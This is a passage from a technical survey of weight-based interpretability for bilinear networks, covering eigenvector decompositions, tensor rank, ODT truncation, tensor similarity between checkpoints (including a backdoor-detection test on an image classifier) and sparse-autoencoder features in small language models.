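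Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, but the directions a network uses need not be. Suppose a score is $(a\cdot x)^2 + (b\cdot x)^2$, where $a$ and $b$ are unit vectors 60 degrees apart. The eigenvectors lie along $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so neither $a$ nor $b$ appears. This output alone can't identify $a$ and $b$, because rotating the pair $(a\cdot x, b\cdot x)$ leaves the sum of its squares unchanged. If a second output is $(a\cdot x)^2 - (b\cdot x)^2$, a CP decomposition of both outputs together recovers $a$ and $b$.

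### Higher-order SVD

The second method needs no chosen direction. It flattens the tensor into a matrix with one row per output, as in the lower bound on rank described earlier, and takes the singular value decomposition:

$$S = \sum_i \sigma_i\; r_i \otimes Q_i .$$

Each $r_i$ is an output direction, $Q_i$ is its interaction matrix, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the pair's importance. One can then decompose each $Q_i$ into eigenvectors as before. This is the simplest form of the decomposition that Sharkey suggested. In the example, the singular values are 1 and about 0.71, and the output directions are $y_1$ and $y_2$.

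In a digit classifier, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second most important direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues found these directions no easier to interpret than the results for individual digits, but expected the method to be more useful for classifiers with more classes.

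The method finds output directions that many classes share, which the first method can't do. Unlike a CP decomposition, it gives little information about how many neurons the layer needs, because ten classes produce at most ten singular values, no matter how high the rank of each $Q_i$ is.

### Digit and clothing classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained their classifiers on MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains images of clothing in the same format. Each network had a linear embedding, one bilinear layer without biases, and a linear layer that produced ten class scores. They trained with AdamW for 20 to 100 epochs, using a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 2,048 images and a weight decay of 1.0, which shrinks the weights during training. They added random noise of norm 0.5 to the images, which is larger than the average digit's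 norm of about 0.3.

Each digit's interaction matrix had 512 eigenvalues, one for each dimension of the layer's input, and only a small fraction were large enough to matter. Passing an eigenvector back through the embedding turns it into an image. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two to the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors generally responded to features that counted against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors responded to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

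The top eigenvectors for the same digit were similar across five training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size of the network. Random directions in the 784-pixel image space would typically have a similarity of about 0.04. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* also compared networks of different sizes. The top eigenvectors of a network with 30 dimensions had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6 with their best matches in one with 300.

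Removing the small eigenvalues had little effect on accuracy. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent when ten eigenvectors were kept per digit, counting positive and negative together, and the drop shrank roughly exponentially as more were kept. In the later experiments, keeping a handful per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01 per cent.

Pearce and colleagues also tested whether the eigenvectors matter in the original network, not only in the truncated one. For each of a digit's top ten positive eigenvectors, they built a mask, a pattern to add to the image, that has a dot product of 1 with that eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. They built the masks from the weights alone, without using any images. Adding masks for the digit 3 made the network misclassify other digits as 3, and lowered accuracy far more than adding masks with the same pixels in random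 order.

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, trained bilinear classifiers to accuracies of 97.8 per cent on MNIST and 84.6 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, then added a gate function they had designed. A few eigenvalues per class still dominated, and the most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. With a gate function, though, the eigenvectors no longer describe the layer's computation exactly.

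### Noise and weight decay change the spectrum

The number of important eigenvalues depends on training as well as on the task. Without added noise, the top eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, which few digits cover. *Weight-based Decomposition* reports that adding noise to every layer removed these artefacts and raised validation accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 per cent.

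Pearce and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what noise does to rank. Their main text associates more noise with a lower-rank spectrum, but in an appendix they measured the effective number of eigenvalues as

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i |\lambda_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues have the same size and the rest are zero. By this measure, input noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. The measurement seems the better guide, since the main text refers to that appendix for support. Noise makes the individual eigenvectors cleaner, which is easy to confuse with having fewer of them. Shifting the training images by up to seven pixels also raised the rank, because the network learned similar patterns at several positions.

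### Reading a labelling rule from the weights

In most of these tests nobody knows the correct decomposition. An exception is a network from a reverse-engineering challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. The network labels MNIST images as true or false, and the challenge is to work out the rule. An image counts as true if it closely resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, with light and dark reversed.

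An earlier solution needed the data set and hints about what to look for. Pearce and colleagues couldn't apply their method to the original network, which isn't bilinear, so they trained a bilinear network with biases on the same task. They took the difference between the true and false scores as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector closely matched the hidden target image.

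A single tied neuron and a constant could compute this rule by squaring $e\cdot x$. The product is large and positive for images like the target and large and negative for images like its negative, so its square is large for both. The bias supplies the threshold. Two smaller eigenvectors seemed to fit details of the training images, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

### From eigenvalues to neurons

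A truncated spectrum gives an upper limit on the number of neurons. Suppose we keep at most $r_+$ positive and $r_-$ negative eigenvectors for each of ten digits. As Arefin and colleagues proved, $\max(r_+, r_-)$ untied neurons can compute each digit's truncated score. Giving every digit its own neurons, with output weights only to that digit's score, takes at most

$$10\,\max(r_+, r_-)$$

neurons for the whole truncated layer.

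The main network in *Weight-based Decomposition* had a bilinear layer with 300 inputs and 300 neurons. If the layer is truncated to ten eigenvectors per digit, the number of neurons it needs depends on the signs of the eigenvalues. If half are positive and half are negative, five neurons per digit are enough, or 50 in total. If all ten have the same sign, 100 in total are enough. The truncated layer therefore needs at most a sixth to a third of the trained width.

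The true minimum may be lower, because this construction gives each digit its own neurons. If the scores for 3 and 8 both contain the product $(a\cdot x)(b\cdot x)$, one neuron can compute it for both. The minimum is at least ten if no digit's truncated score is a weighted sum of the others.

Matching the trained layer exactly very likely takes all 300 neurons, though a third of them or fewer could match its truncated version. Ten quadratic scores in 300 inputs have 451,500 coefficients, while 299 untied neurons have at most 181,792 free parameters. By the earlier argument about random weights, almost every choice of weights at width 300 gives a function that needs all 300 neurons.

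The trained network may still spread each digit across many neurons. In the example at the start of this section, the output $x_1^2$ has one nonzero eigenvalue, so one neuron could compute it, but the two neurons each contribute half. Both are necessary because the other output depends on their difference. In a wide layer, hundreds of neurons can contribute to each output, with their unwanted parts cancelling.

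The weights show how far this happens. For an eigenvector $e$ of the interaction matrix for output direction $q$,

$$\lambda = \sum_{a=1}^{m} (q\cdot w_a)\,(u_a\cdot e)\,(v_a\cdot e),$$

with one term for each neuron. For $x_1^2$ in the example, the two terms are $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A large eigenvalue could come from one neuron, from 300 small contributions, or from large contributions that mostly cancel. Pearce and colleagues studied the eigenvalues rather than these separate contributions, so their results concern the number of neurons needed and leave open how many neurons each mechanism is spread over.

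For the same reason, similar eigenvectors in two training runs don't imply similar neurons. A similar result appears in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), which uses bilinear networks to break a language model's internal vectors into quadratic features. The features covered a stable input subspace, although the individual features varied.

A single eigenvector can also combine more than one mechanism. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes an eigenvector for the digit 1 whose positive and negative parts correspond to 1s with different slants. It predicts that if each image contained a digit in only one quarter of the frame, single eigenvectors would mix unrelated features from all four quarters.

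### Preserved accuracy is not a preserved function

The neuron count above assumes that the truncated layer can replace the original, based on the network's accuracy after truncation. Accuracy depends only on which of the ten scores is largest, so truncation can change the scores without affecting it. For example, if the two leading scores change from 9 and 3 to 4 and 3, the network still picks the same class, but its confidence in that class over the other falls from 99.8 to 73 per cent.

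Abohwo and Mosen's bilinear and SwiGLU networks had the same accuracy after training on MNIST, 97.8 per cent, but the bilinear network's loss was 0.143, about twice the SwiGLU network's 0.073. Loss also depends on confidence, so it can differ between networks that are equally accurate.

Many small eigenvalues can also contribute more to a score together than one large eigenvalue does. Suppose a digit has one eigenvalue of 10 and 299 eigenvalues of 0.1. On standard normal inputs, the large eigenvalue adds 10 to the average score and the small ones together add about 30, so dropping the small ones would remove about three quarters of the average score. If every digit had a similar set of small eigenvalues, dropping them would lower all ten scores by about the same amount, and the chosen class would rarely change.

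A classifier's probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Adding $|x|^2$ to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but raises every eigenvalue of each digit's matrix by 1, which turns a low-rank matrix into a full-rank one. The rank of one digit's matrix therefore depends partly on which of these equivalent sets of scores the network learned, and weight decay probably helps to keep the rank low. The labelling challenge avoided this problem by using the difference between two scores.

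A stricter test measures the error in the outputs themselves. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) applied this test to quadratic approximations of ordinary MLPs. For Gaussian inputs, they derived formulas for the quadratic with the smallest average squared error. They used the method on a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. The exact formulas required too much computation for a realistic distribution of digits, so they started from a simple Gaussian fit and refined it by gradient descent on artificial digits.

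At the end of training, the quadratic explained over 95 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs. A linear function also fitted well early in training, but its error rose sharply between about 500 and 4,000 steps, while the error of the quadratic stayed nearly constant. One can therefore apply the eigendecomposition to a ReLU network and measure how much of its output the quadratic misses. For truncated bilinear layers, the share of variance explained would be more informative than accuracy, and one could compute it for each number of eigenvectors kept.

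### Bilinear and ReLU neurons on the same task

Whether a trained layer spreads its mechanisms over many neurons is easier to study when the task has known parts. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, split the input into three blocks and trained networks to compute

$$y = x_1^\top A\,x_2 + x_2^\top B\,x_3 ,$$

where each $x_i$ is now a vector. The two terms share $x_2$, so a network could easily entangle them. Nema and colleagues classified each neuron by the blocks to which it gave large weights.

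In the bilinear network, a large proportion of neurons were inactive, and each of the others served only one of the two terms. In the ReLU network, most neurons used all three blocks. When Nema and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed most to the first term, the bilinear network lost nearly all of its performance on that term but kept over 90 per cent of its performance on the second. In the ReLU network, performance on both terms deteriorated together.

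The function doesn't force this separation, even in a bilinear layer. Suppose each term is a single product, so that $y = (a\cdot x_1)(b\cdot x_2) + (c\cdot x_2)(f\cdot x_3)$. Then

$$y = \tfrac12\big((b+c)\cdot x_2\big)\big(a\cdot x_1 + f\cdot x_3\big) + \tfrac12\big((b-c)\cdot x_2\big)\big(a\cdot x_1 - f\cdot x_3\big),$$

which is also two neurons, both of which mix the terms. The two layers have the same symmetrised tensor and therefore the same ranks. If trained bilinear networks prefer the separated version, the cause must lie in the training process.

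Nema and colleagues offer a theoretical reason that applies to interaction matrices rather than neurons. They show that, under gradient flow with squared error and small starting weights, the strengths of a target matrix's perpendicular components evolve independently as long as the learned matrix stays aligned with those components. They distinguish the property they study from neuron-level modularity, so their neuron result goes beyond what the theory explains.

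They also trained networks of matched size on arithmetic modulo 97, where results wrap around after 96. For each possible answer, they built a $97\times97$ table of the network's score for that answer on every input pair. For multiplication, after subtracting row and column averages, about 25 dimensions accounted for 90 per cent of the squared size of the tables from bilinear, SwiGLU and GeGLU networks. By contrast, a table of the correct results, with a 1 wherever the product equals a given nonzero answer and 0 elsewhere, has rank 96. A network can answer correctly with tables of much lower rank because the right answer only has to get the highest score.

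The results for addition were different. Nema and colleagues wrote each table as a sum of waves and calculated the entropy of their strengths, which is low when a few waves dominate. A table that is 1 for correct sums and 0 elsewhere uses 97 equally strong waves, so its entropy is $\log 97$, or 4.57. The bilinear network's tables had an entropy of about 3.5, equivalent to 33 equal waves, while the ReLU network's were below 2, equivalent to at most seven. Nema and colleagues take this as evidence that the bilinear network learned the structure of addition and the ReLU network memorised a few frequencies.

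The ReLU tables had lower rank, however, because each wave is a rank-one table. So a bilinear layer doesn't always learn lower-rank scores than a ReLU layer, and how closely a table matches the ideal one is a separate question from its rank. Nema and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to perception or other open-ended problems, since their tasks all have a clear algebraic structure.

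### Low-rank training in ordinary MLPs

Ordinary MLPs can also have a different kind of low-rank structure. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) studied the matrix rank of the changes that training makes to the weights. Their theorem covers a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and $K$ outputs, where $K$ is less than half the number of inputs $d$. The inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, starting from small weights with perpendicular columns.

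The theorem bounds how much each step can change the weights outside one block, in a fixed set of coordinates that depends only on the starting weights and the first gradient. If the width equals $d$, this block is $2K \times 2K$. For ten classes and 784 pixels, it contains 400 of the matrix's roughly 615,000 entries. In simulations, the block accounted for almost all of the change in the weights. The pattern was weaker with Adam than with plain gradient descent, and much weaker for ReLU than for smooth activations.

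A layer whose weight matrix has low rank can still need many neurons. If all the input directions lie in a 20-dimensional space, 784 neurons can still compute 784 different nonlinear functions of the same 20 numbers. The number of neurons needed is limited in a bilinear layer, where each output is a quadratic function of the 20 inputs and needs at most 20 neurons, so ten outputs need at most 200. Smooth activations such as SiLU have no such limit in general, because neurons with the same input direction but different scales can compute linearly independent functions.

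In one experiment, Xu and colleagues did reduce the number of neurons. On Fashion-MNIST, they replaced a network that had three hidden layers of 784 neurons each with one that had only 20 neurons in each of the first two hidden layers. The third layer still had 784 neurons but received only 20 inputs. Over five trials, the two networks had nearly identical test loss and accuracy throughout training when the smaller one started in the subspace that the theory identifies. When it started in a random subspace instead, it got stuck at a much worse solution.

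The match shows that 20 neurons in each of the first two layers can do as well as 784 under that training procedure, but they may not match the best network of width 784, since Xu and colleagues think all the networks probably stopped at local minima. In a harder test, they trained only the final layers of an image network on CIFAR-10. The low-rank version was about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the full one, and doubling its rank to $4K$ narrowed the gap.

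## Several layers treated as one tensor

In a single bilinear layer, each neuron contributes one rank-one term, so the weight tensor's rank can't exceed the number of neurons. When one bilinear layer feeds into another, the second multiplies the first layer's outputs together, so each term comes from a combination of neurons instead of just one.

### Expanding two layers

Let $n_a(x) = (u_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$ be the product that first-layer neuron $a$ computes, and let $u'_b$, $v'_b$ and $w'_b$ be the directions of second-layer neuron $b$. Substituting the first layer's output, $\sum_a w_a n_a(x)$, into the second layer gives

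$$F(x) = \sum_{a}\sum_{a'} C_{aa'}\, n_a(x)\,n_{a'}(x), \qquad C_{aa'} = \sum_b (u'_b\cdot w_a)(v'_b\cdot w_{a'})\,w'_b .$$

Each $n_a$ is quadratic, so $F$ is a polynomial of degree four. Its weight tensor has five slots, one for the output and four for copies of the input:

$$T = \sum_a\sum_{a'} C_{aa'}\otimes u_a\otimes v_a\otimes u_{a'}\otimes v_{a'} .$$

Suppose each layer has 64 neurons. Each second-layer neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the first-layer neurons, giving $64\times65/2 = 2{,}080$ distinct pairs. Multiplying out all 64 second-layer neurons gives 133,120 products, but these use the same 2,080 pairs with different coefficients. The function is therefore a weighted sum of only 2,080 products, each with four linear factors. The order of the slots matters in the weight tensor, so it has up to $64^2 = 4{,}096$ terms.

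For almost all weights, no shorter CP decomposition of $T$ exists if the network has at least 64 inputs. The part of $T$ for any one output can be flattened into a matrix, with the first and third input slots as rows and the second and fourth as columns. When the vectors $u_a$ are linearly independent and the $v_a$ are too, the rank of this matrix equals the number of nonzero coefficients, which is 4,096. By the flattening bound from earlier, $T$ therefore has CP rank 4,096, although only 128 neurons produced it. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (2017) uses the same bound to compare shallow and deep networks.

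### Rank grows much faster than the number of neurons

*On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning* (Cohen, Sharir and Shashua, 2015) proves a general version for networks that multiply pairs of outputs at every layer. If the tensor has $N$ input slots, its CP rank is at least $r^{N/2}$ for almost all weights, where $r$ is the smaller of the number of first-layer neurons and the number of inputs per slot. The result still holds when all copies of a layer share their weights, which gives the tensor of a stack of tied bilinear layers. The table applies the bound to layers of 64 neurons, with at least 64 inputs and at least 64 numbers passing between layers.

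| Layers | Neurons | Degree | CP rank is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| 2 | 128 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 192 | 8 | 16.8 million |
| 4 | 256 | 16 | $2.8\times10^{14}$ |

Each extra layer adds 64 neurons but squares the bound. Conversely, Cohen and colleagues show that a deep network can reproduce any shallow one of this kind with only polynomially more weights.

In their image classifiers, each slot receives a different patch of the image, whereas every slot in a stack of bilinear layers receives the same $x$. The stack's function therefore determines only the symmetrised tensor, which could have a lower rank.

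An example shows that the saving from depth can survive symmetrising. Take

$$f(x) = (x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_{64}^2)^2 .$$

Two layers compute $f(x)=|x|^4$ for 64 inputs with 65 tied neurons, 64 that square one input each and one that squares the sum of those squares. A single layer of neurons that output fourth powers, $(\ell\cdot x)^4$, needs at least 2,080. Every second derivative of such a neuron is a multiple of $(\ell\cdot x)^2$, so with $m$ neurons the second derivatives of the output span at most $m$ dimensions. The second derivatives of $f$ are $8x_ix_j$ for different $i$ and $j$, and $4|x|^2+8x_i^2$ for repeated $i$. They span all 2,080 dimensions of the quadratic functions of 64 inputs. Even if each neuron could multiply four different weighted sums, its second derivatives would span at most six dimensions, and the layer would need at least 347 neurons. Both bounds also hold for arbitrarily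 close approximation, because they come from the rank of a matrix, which can't increase in a limit.

A high CP rank therefore no longer indicates that a network needs many neurons, though it still gives a weak lower bound on their number. With $m$ neurons in the first of two layers, the weight tensor has at most $m^2$ terms, so a tensor of rank $R$ needs at least $\sqrt R$ first-layer neurons.

The layers are a far more compact description than a list of rank-one terms. They form a tree, with the last layer's tensor at the root and a copy of the previous layer's tensor attached to each of its two input slots. With $L$ layers, the tree contains $2^L-1$ tensors, of which only $L$ are different. With 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 64 numbers passing between its layers, our two-layer network stores 24,576 weights, while the full five-way array has about 1.07 billion entries.

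### Finding a smaller tree in a trained network

If CP rank is the wrong measure for a deep network, we can instead measure how much information has to pass between its layers. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) studied this in image classifiers called χ-nets. A χ-net has a linear embedding, a stack of $L$ bilinear layers and a linear output layer. It appends a 1 to the input of each bilinear layer, so the network can use low-degree terms as well as products of degree $2^L$.

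The connection between two layers is called a bond, and its dimension is the number of values that pass along it. A singular value decomposition of one layer can rank the directions in a bond, but it doesn't account for what other layers do with them. Suppose the first layer outputs $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the second layer multiplies $x_2^2$ by 0.001 before using it. The two outputs are equally large within the first layer, although $x_2^2$ hardly affects the result.

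Dooms and colleagues designed an algorithm, ODT (orthogonalisation, diagonalisation and truncation), that ranks each direction by its contribution to the network's full tensor. It first works upward from the input, replacing each layer's outputs with combinations whose tensors are perpendicular and of equal size. It folds the matrix that undoes this change into the next layer, so the network still computes the same function. The algorithm then works back from the output and calculates a Gram matrix for each bond. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how much each direction contributes to the full tensor. Finally, the algorithm removes the directions that contribute least.

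In a three-layer network, the unfolded tree has 15 bonds. If truncation removes at most a fraction $\varepsilon^2/15$ of the squared size at each bond, the full tensor changes by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its own size. This error bound doesn't cover the change in the network's loss, which Dooms and colleagues left for later work.

They tested ODT on a three-layer network trained on SVHN, photographs of house-number digits that are harder to classify than MNIST's. The network had 256 hidden dimensions and an accuracy of about 85 per cent. Removing about 70 per cent of its dimensions didn't lower its accuracy, and removing about 90 per cent lowered it only slightly. The table gives the effective dimension of each bond, a count that gives small singular values little weight.

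| Bond | SVD of each layer | ODT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The layers look complicated in isolation, but the network as a whole uses few directions. The effective dimension was about 14 at every bond, excluding the direction for the constant 1.

Products with the constant also made up about 90 per cent of the size of the first two layers' tensors. A product of a feature and a constant is linear in that feature, so these layers mostly added features together. The network could represent polynomials of degree eight, but most of its multiplication happened in the last layer. This made it possible to trace each digit's top eigenvector back to the pixels, where it resembled a typical example of the digit.

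The 90 per cent refers to weights, not outputs on real images. ODT uses no data, so the constant's importance depends on the pixel scale. The small components can also matter. Dooms and colleagues describe an image of a 3 that looked rather like a 9. The strongest feature favoured 9, but many weaker features counted against it, so 3 scored slightly higher.

A smaller bond doesn't necessarily mean fewer neurons either, because ODT's directions are mixtures of neurons. Removing 90 per cent of 256 dimensions evenly across bonds would leave about 26 per bond. A quadratic layer with 26 inputs can use $26\times27/2 = 351$ different products, so it might still need all 256 of its neurons. Fewer neurons are certain to be enough only at 22 dimensions or fewer, where there are at most 253 products. If a layer used only the constant and 14 other directions, 120 tied neurons would be enough for any number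 of outputs.

The χ-nets scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points lower than their ReLU counterparts at each depth from one to four layers, although Dooms and colleagues describe the two as equal. With four layers, the χ-net reached 86.5 per cent accuracy and the ReLU network 88.0 per cent. Scaling ODT to larger networks would also be a problem, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the hidden dimension and its memory use with the third. At LLaMA-3-8B's dimension of 4,096, a single layer's tensor would take about 275 gigabytes to store in 32-bit numbers.

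### Comparing two networks through their tensors

A related calculation compares two networks without building either one's full tensor. The result, which Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call tensor similarity, is the cosine similarity of the two tensors, or their inner product divided by the product of their norms.

For two single bilinear layers, the inner product of the symmetrised tensors is a sum over pairs of neurons, one from each layer, and the layers can have different widths. Each pair contributes the inner product of its effective atoms, given by the earlier formula. Replacing a neuron with copies that split its output weight between them leaves the sum unchanged, so the similarity score stays the same when a mechanism moves from one neuron to many. The two tied neurons and the single untied neuron that compute $x_1^2-x_2^2$ have a similarity of exactly 1.

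A score of 1 means that one function is a positive multiple of the other, so they are equal only if their sizes also match. If one layer is rescaled to fit the other as closely as possible, a score of $s$ gives a relative squared error of $1-s^2$ between the two tensors, which is about 2 per cent for a score of 0.99.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues connect this score to the networks' behaviour on random inputs. Take two quadratic functions with symmetric matrices $P$ and $Q$. If the inputs are independent standard normal numbers, the average product of the two outputs is

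$$2\sum_{j,k}P_{jk}Q_{jk} + \Big(\sum_j P_{jj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j Q_{jj}\Big).$$

The first part is twice the inner product of the symmetrised tensors, and the second is the product of the average outputs. The whole expression, used as an inner product, is called the Gaussian metric, and the similarity it gives equals the cosine similarity of the outputs on Gaussian inputs. For higher degrees the expression has more terms, but it can still be computed from the weights alone.

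For deeper networks, they use a layer-by-layer calculation that they credit to Dooms and colleagues. It keeps a matrix $G$ whose entries compare each output of one network's current layer with each output of the other's. At the input, $G$ is the identity matrix. Marking the second network's vectors with hats, the calculation compares neuron $a$ of the first network with neuron $b$ of the second by

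$$K_{ab} = (u_a^\top G\,\hat u_b)(v_a^\top G\,\hat v_b) + (u_a^\top G\,\hat v_b)(v_a^\top G\,\hat u_b),$$

and then updates the matrix to

$$G_{\text{new}} = \sum_{a,b} K_{ab}\; w_a \hat w_b^\top .$$

After the last layer, the sum of $G$'s diagonal gives the inner product, up to a constant that cancels in the score. For two bilinear layers with the same dimensions as LLaMA-3-8B's MLP layers, $K$ would have about 206 million entries, so this comparison needs much less computation than ODT.

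This calculation includes only the first part of the Gaussian expression, so it gives $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ a similarity of 0. Their outputs on Gaussian inputs actually have a cosine similarity of $1/3$, because both are always positive.

It also symmetrises each layer separately, because symmetrising over all the input slots at once would lose the tree structure. As a result, two networks can compute the same function and still get a low score. For example, one network's first layer might compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, which its second layer multiplies, while the other's first layer computes $x_1x_2$, which its second layer squares. Both networks compute $x_1^2x_2^2$, but $G$ is zero after the first layer, so their similarity is 0. For stacked layers, a score of 1 still means that the functions match up to scale, but a lower score doesn't mean that they differ.

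### Four tests of tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested the measure by comparing checkpoints, which are versions of a network saved at different stages of training. Two of the tests used SVHN and a network with a single bilinear layer of 256 neurons.

In the first experiment, they trained the network on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time, with 20 epochs per stage. Once all ten digits were included, they continued training as a control, then removed the 9s and later put them back. Validation accuracy was between 83 and 85 per cent at every stage. They then compared checkpoints using only the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9. Checkpoints from before the network had seen a 9 resembled those from after the 9s were removed, and both groups were nearly perpendicular to the checkpoints trained with 9s. Comparisons of raw weights or outputs showed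 the change much less clearly.

The second test inserted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network produce wrong outputs when its input contains a trigger. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues stamped a small black diamond on 10 per cent of the training images and labelled them all as 9. The trigger worked 96 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. For each measure, they took the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack (both before or both after) and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides.

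| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, score for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity was more sensitive than any other measure that didn't require the trigger, but it needs an earlier checkpoint for comparison. Harmless training also changes the function, so a difference of 0.24 doesn't by itself reveal a backdoor.

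The third test used a network with one bilinear layer, trained on addition modulo 113. Such networks often memorise their training examples first and learn the general rule much later, which is known as grokking. The similarities between checkpoints formed three groups, matching the untrained, memorising and final networks. They also showed that the function kept changing after validation accuracy reached 100%. The waves the network used to represent numbers settled only near the end of the 100,000 training steps.

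For the fourth test, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters on about 3.9 billion tokens from The Pile, a large public collection of text. Across 101 checkpoints, tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures mainly separated the earliest checkpoints from the rest. They didn't identify what changed at each transition. Both layers were attention layers, in a version that multiplies two attention patterns, so the model had no MLP neurons. The test shows that the calculation works for a small transformer, but it provides no evidence about how neurons are used.

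### What the score can reveal about neurons

For single layers, tensor similarity can determine whether two layers of different widths compute the same function. It can also measure how much a narrower replacement loses, and it could serve as the objective when fitting one. It can't determine how many neurons the function needs, which Arefin and colleagues define as the atom rank, because comparing two layers doesn't rule out a third that is narrower than both.

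Noise of one part in a million at least doubled the atom rank of the earlier layer of 2,048 neurons, half of them copies of the rest. But the same noise would typically lower the similarity between the original and noisy layers from 1 by only about one part in a trillion.

### The cost of polynomial layers and Gaussian inputs

These methods need the whole network to be a polynomial, which rules out most current language models. A ReGLU layer has a different tensor in each region of its inputs, and the number of regions can multiply with each added layer. SwiGLU has an infinite power series, so it isn't a polynomial. Neither is the normalisation step in standard transformers, which divides a vector by a measure of its size. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average instead and folded this constant into the weights after training. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues see multiplicative networks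 as useful test beds even if they never match standard ones. The next section compares the two for language models.

Biases also matter, because a bilinear layer without them gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained such layers to find the second-largest of four numbers. On six input distributions that they describe as symmetric about zero, accuracy levelled off at about 50 per cent or lower, while on three others it exceeded 90 per cent. Appending a 1 to the input allows the layer to give different outputs for $x$ and $-x$.

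The same experiment tested how well tensor similarity predicts the similarity of outputs when inputs aren't Gaussian. The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. It fell to 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the four inputs was always $-10$. The network learned never to choose that input, so many of its weights had little effect on its outputs but still counted towards the tensor similarity.

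Gaussian inputs are a less natural choice for deeper networks. A three-layer network can compute $x_1^8$, whose squared output is $x_1^{16}$. Over 90 per cent of the average of $x_1^{16}$ comes from the 0.3 per cent of inputs where $x_1$ is above 3 or below $-3$. A comparison based on this average would mostly measure behaviour on rare, extreme inputs.

Starting the calculation with the data's covariance matrix instead of the identity accounts for correlated inputs. Matching other features of the data is harder, because the exact average for an $L$-layer network depends on averages of products of up to $2^{L+1}$ inputs, or eight for two layers and 16 for three. Using those averages would generally also break the tree structure that makes the calculation feasible.

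## What the weights of language models show

Pearce and colleagues also trained three language models with bilinear MLP layers. They trained the smallest, which has six layers and about 33 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. They trained the other two, which have 162 and 335 million parameters, on about 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Each MLP layer in the smallest model has 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 2,048 untied neurons, the same shape as the running example in the section on generic rank.

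Pearce and colleagues took their output directions from sparse autoencoders, because an MLP layer in the middle of a language model passes its output to later layers and so has no class scores to use as directions.

### Features as directions

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's internal vectors from a few entries in a long dictionary. In the standard form, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) sets out, an encoder turns a vector $h$ into a code $z$ that has many more entries than $h$, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of $h$. Leaving out constants, the approximation is

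$$h \approx \sum_r z_r f_r ,$$

where each $f_r$ is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature. Training makes most entries of $z$ zero. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Pearce and colleagues kept the 30 largest entries of each code and set the rest to zero. Their main dictionaries had four times as many features as the vector had dimensions, so 2,048 for the smallest model. Each output feature has an encoder direction $e$, and the feature's activation is the layer's output along $e$ (before the rule about the 30 largest entries applies). That makes $e$ an output direction like any other, with its own interaction matrix $Q$. If a second autoencoder describes the layer's input, the activation is approximately

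$$\sum_{r}\sum_{s} z_r z_s\; f_r^\top Q f_s .$$

This is Sharkey's pairwise formula with learned features. With 30 input features active, there are 465 pairs to consider out of about 2.1 million possible pairs.

The analysis now depends on data, because the autoencoders learned their features from the model's activity on text. Pearce and colleagues list this as a limitation. The features can also be hard to interpret. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) objects that the usual methods assume every feature has a meaning, although the autoencoder's training objective also shapes what a feature does.

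### A circuit for "not"

In layer 4 of the TinyStories model, for example, the method finds two output features that point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Both activate on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One makes positive words like "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the other does the same for negative words like "bad" and "hurt".

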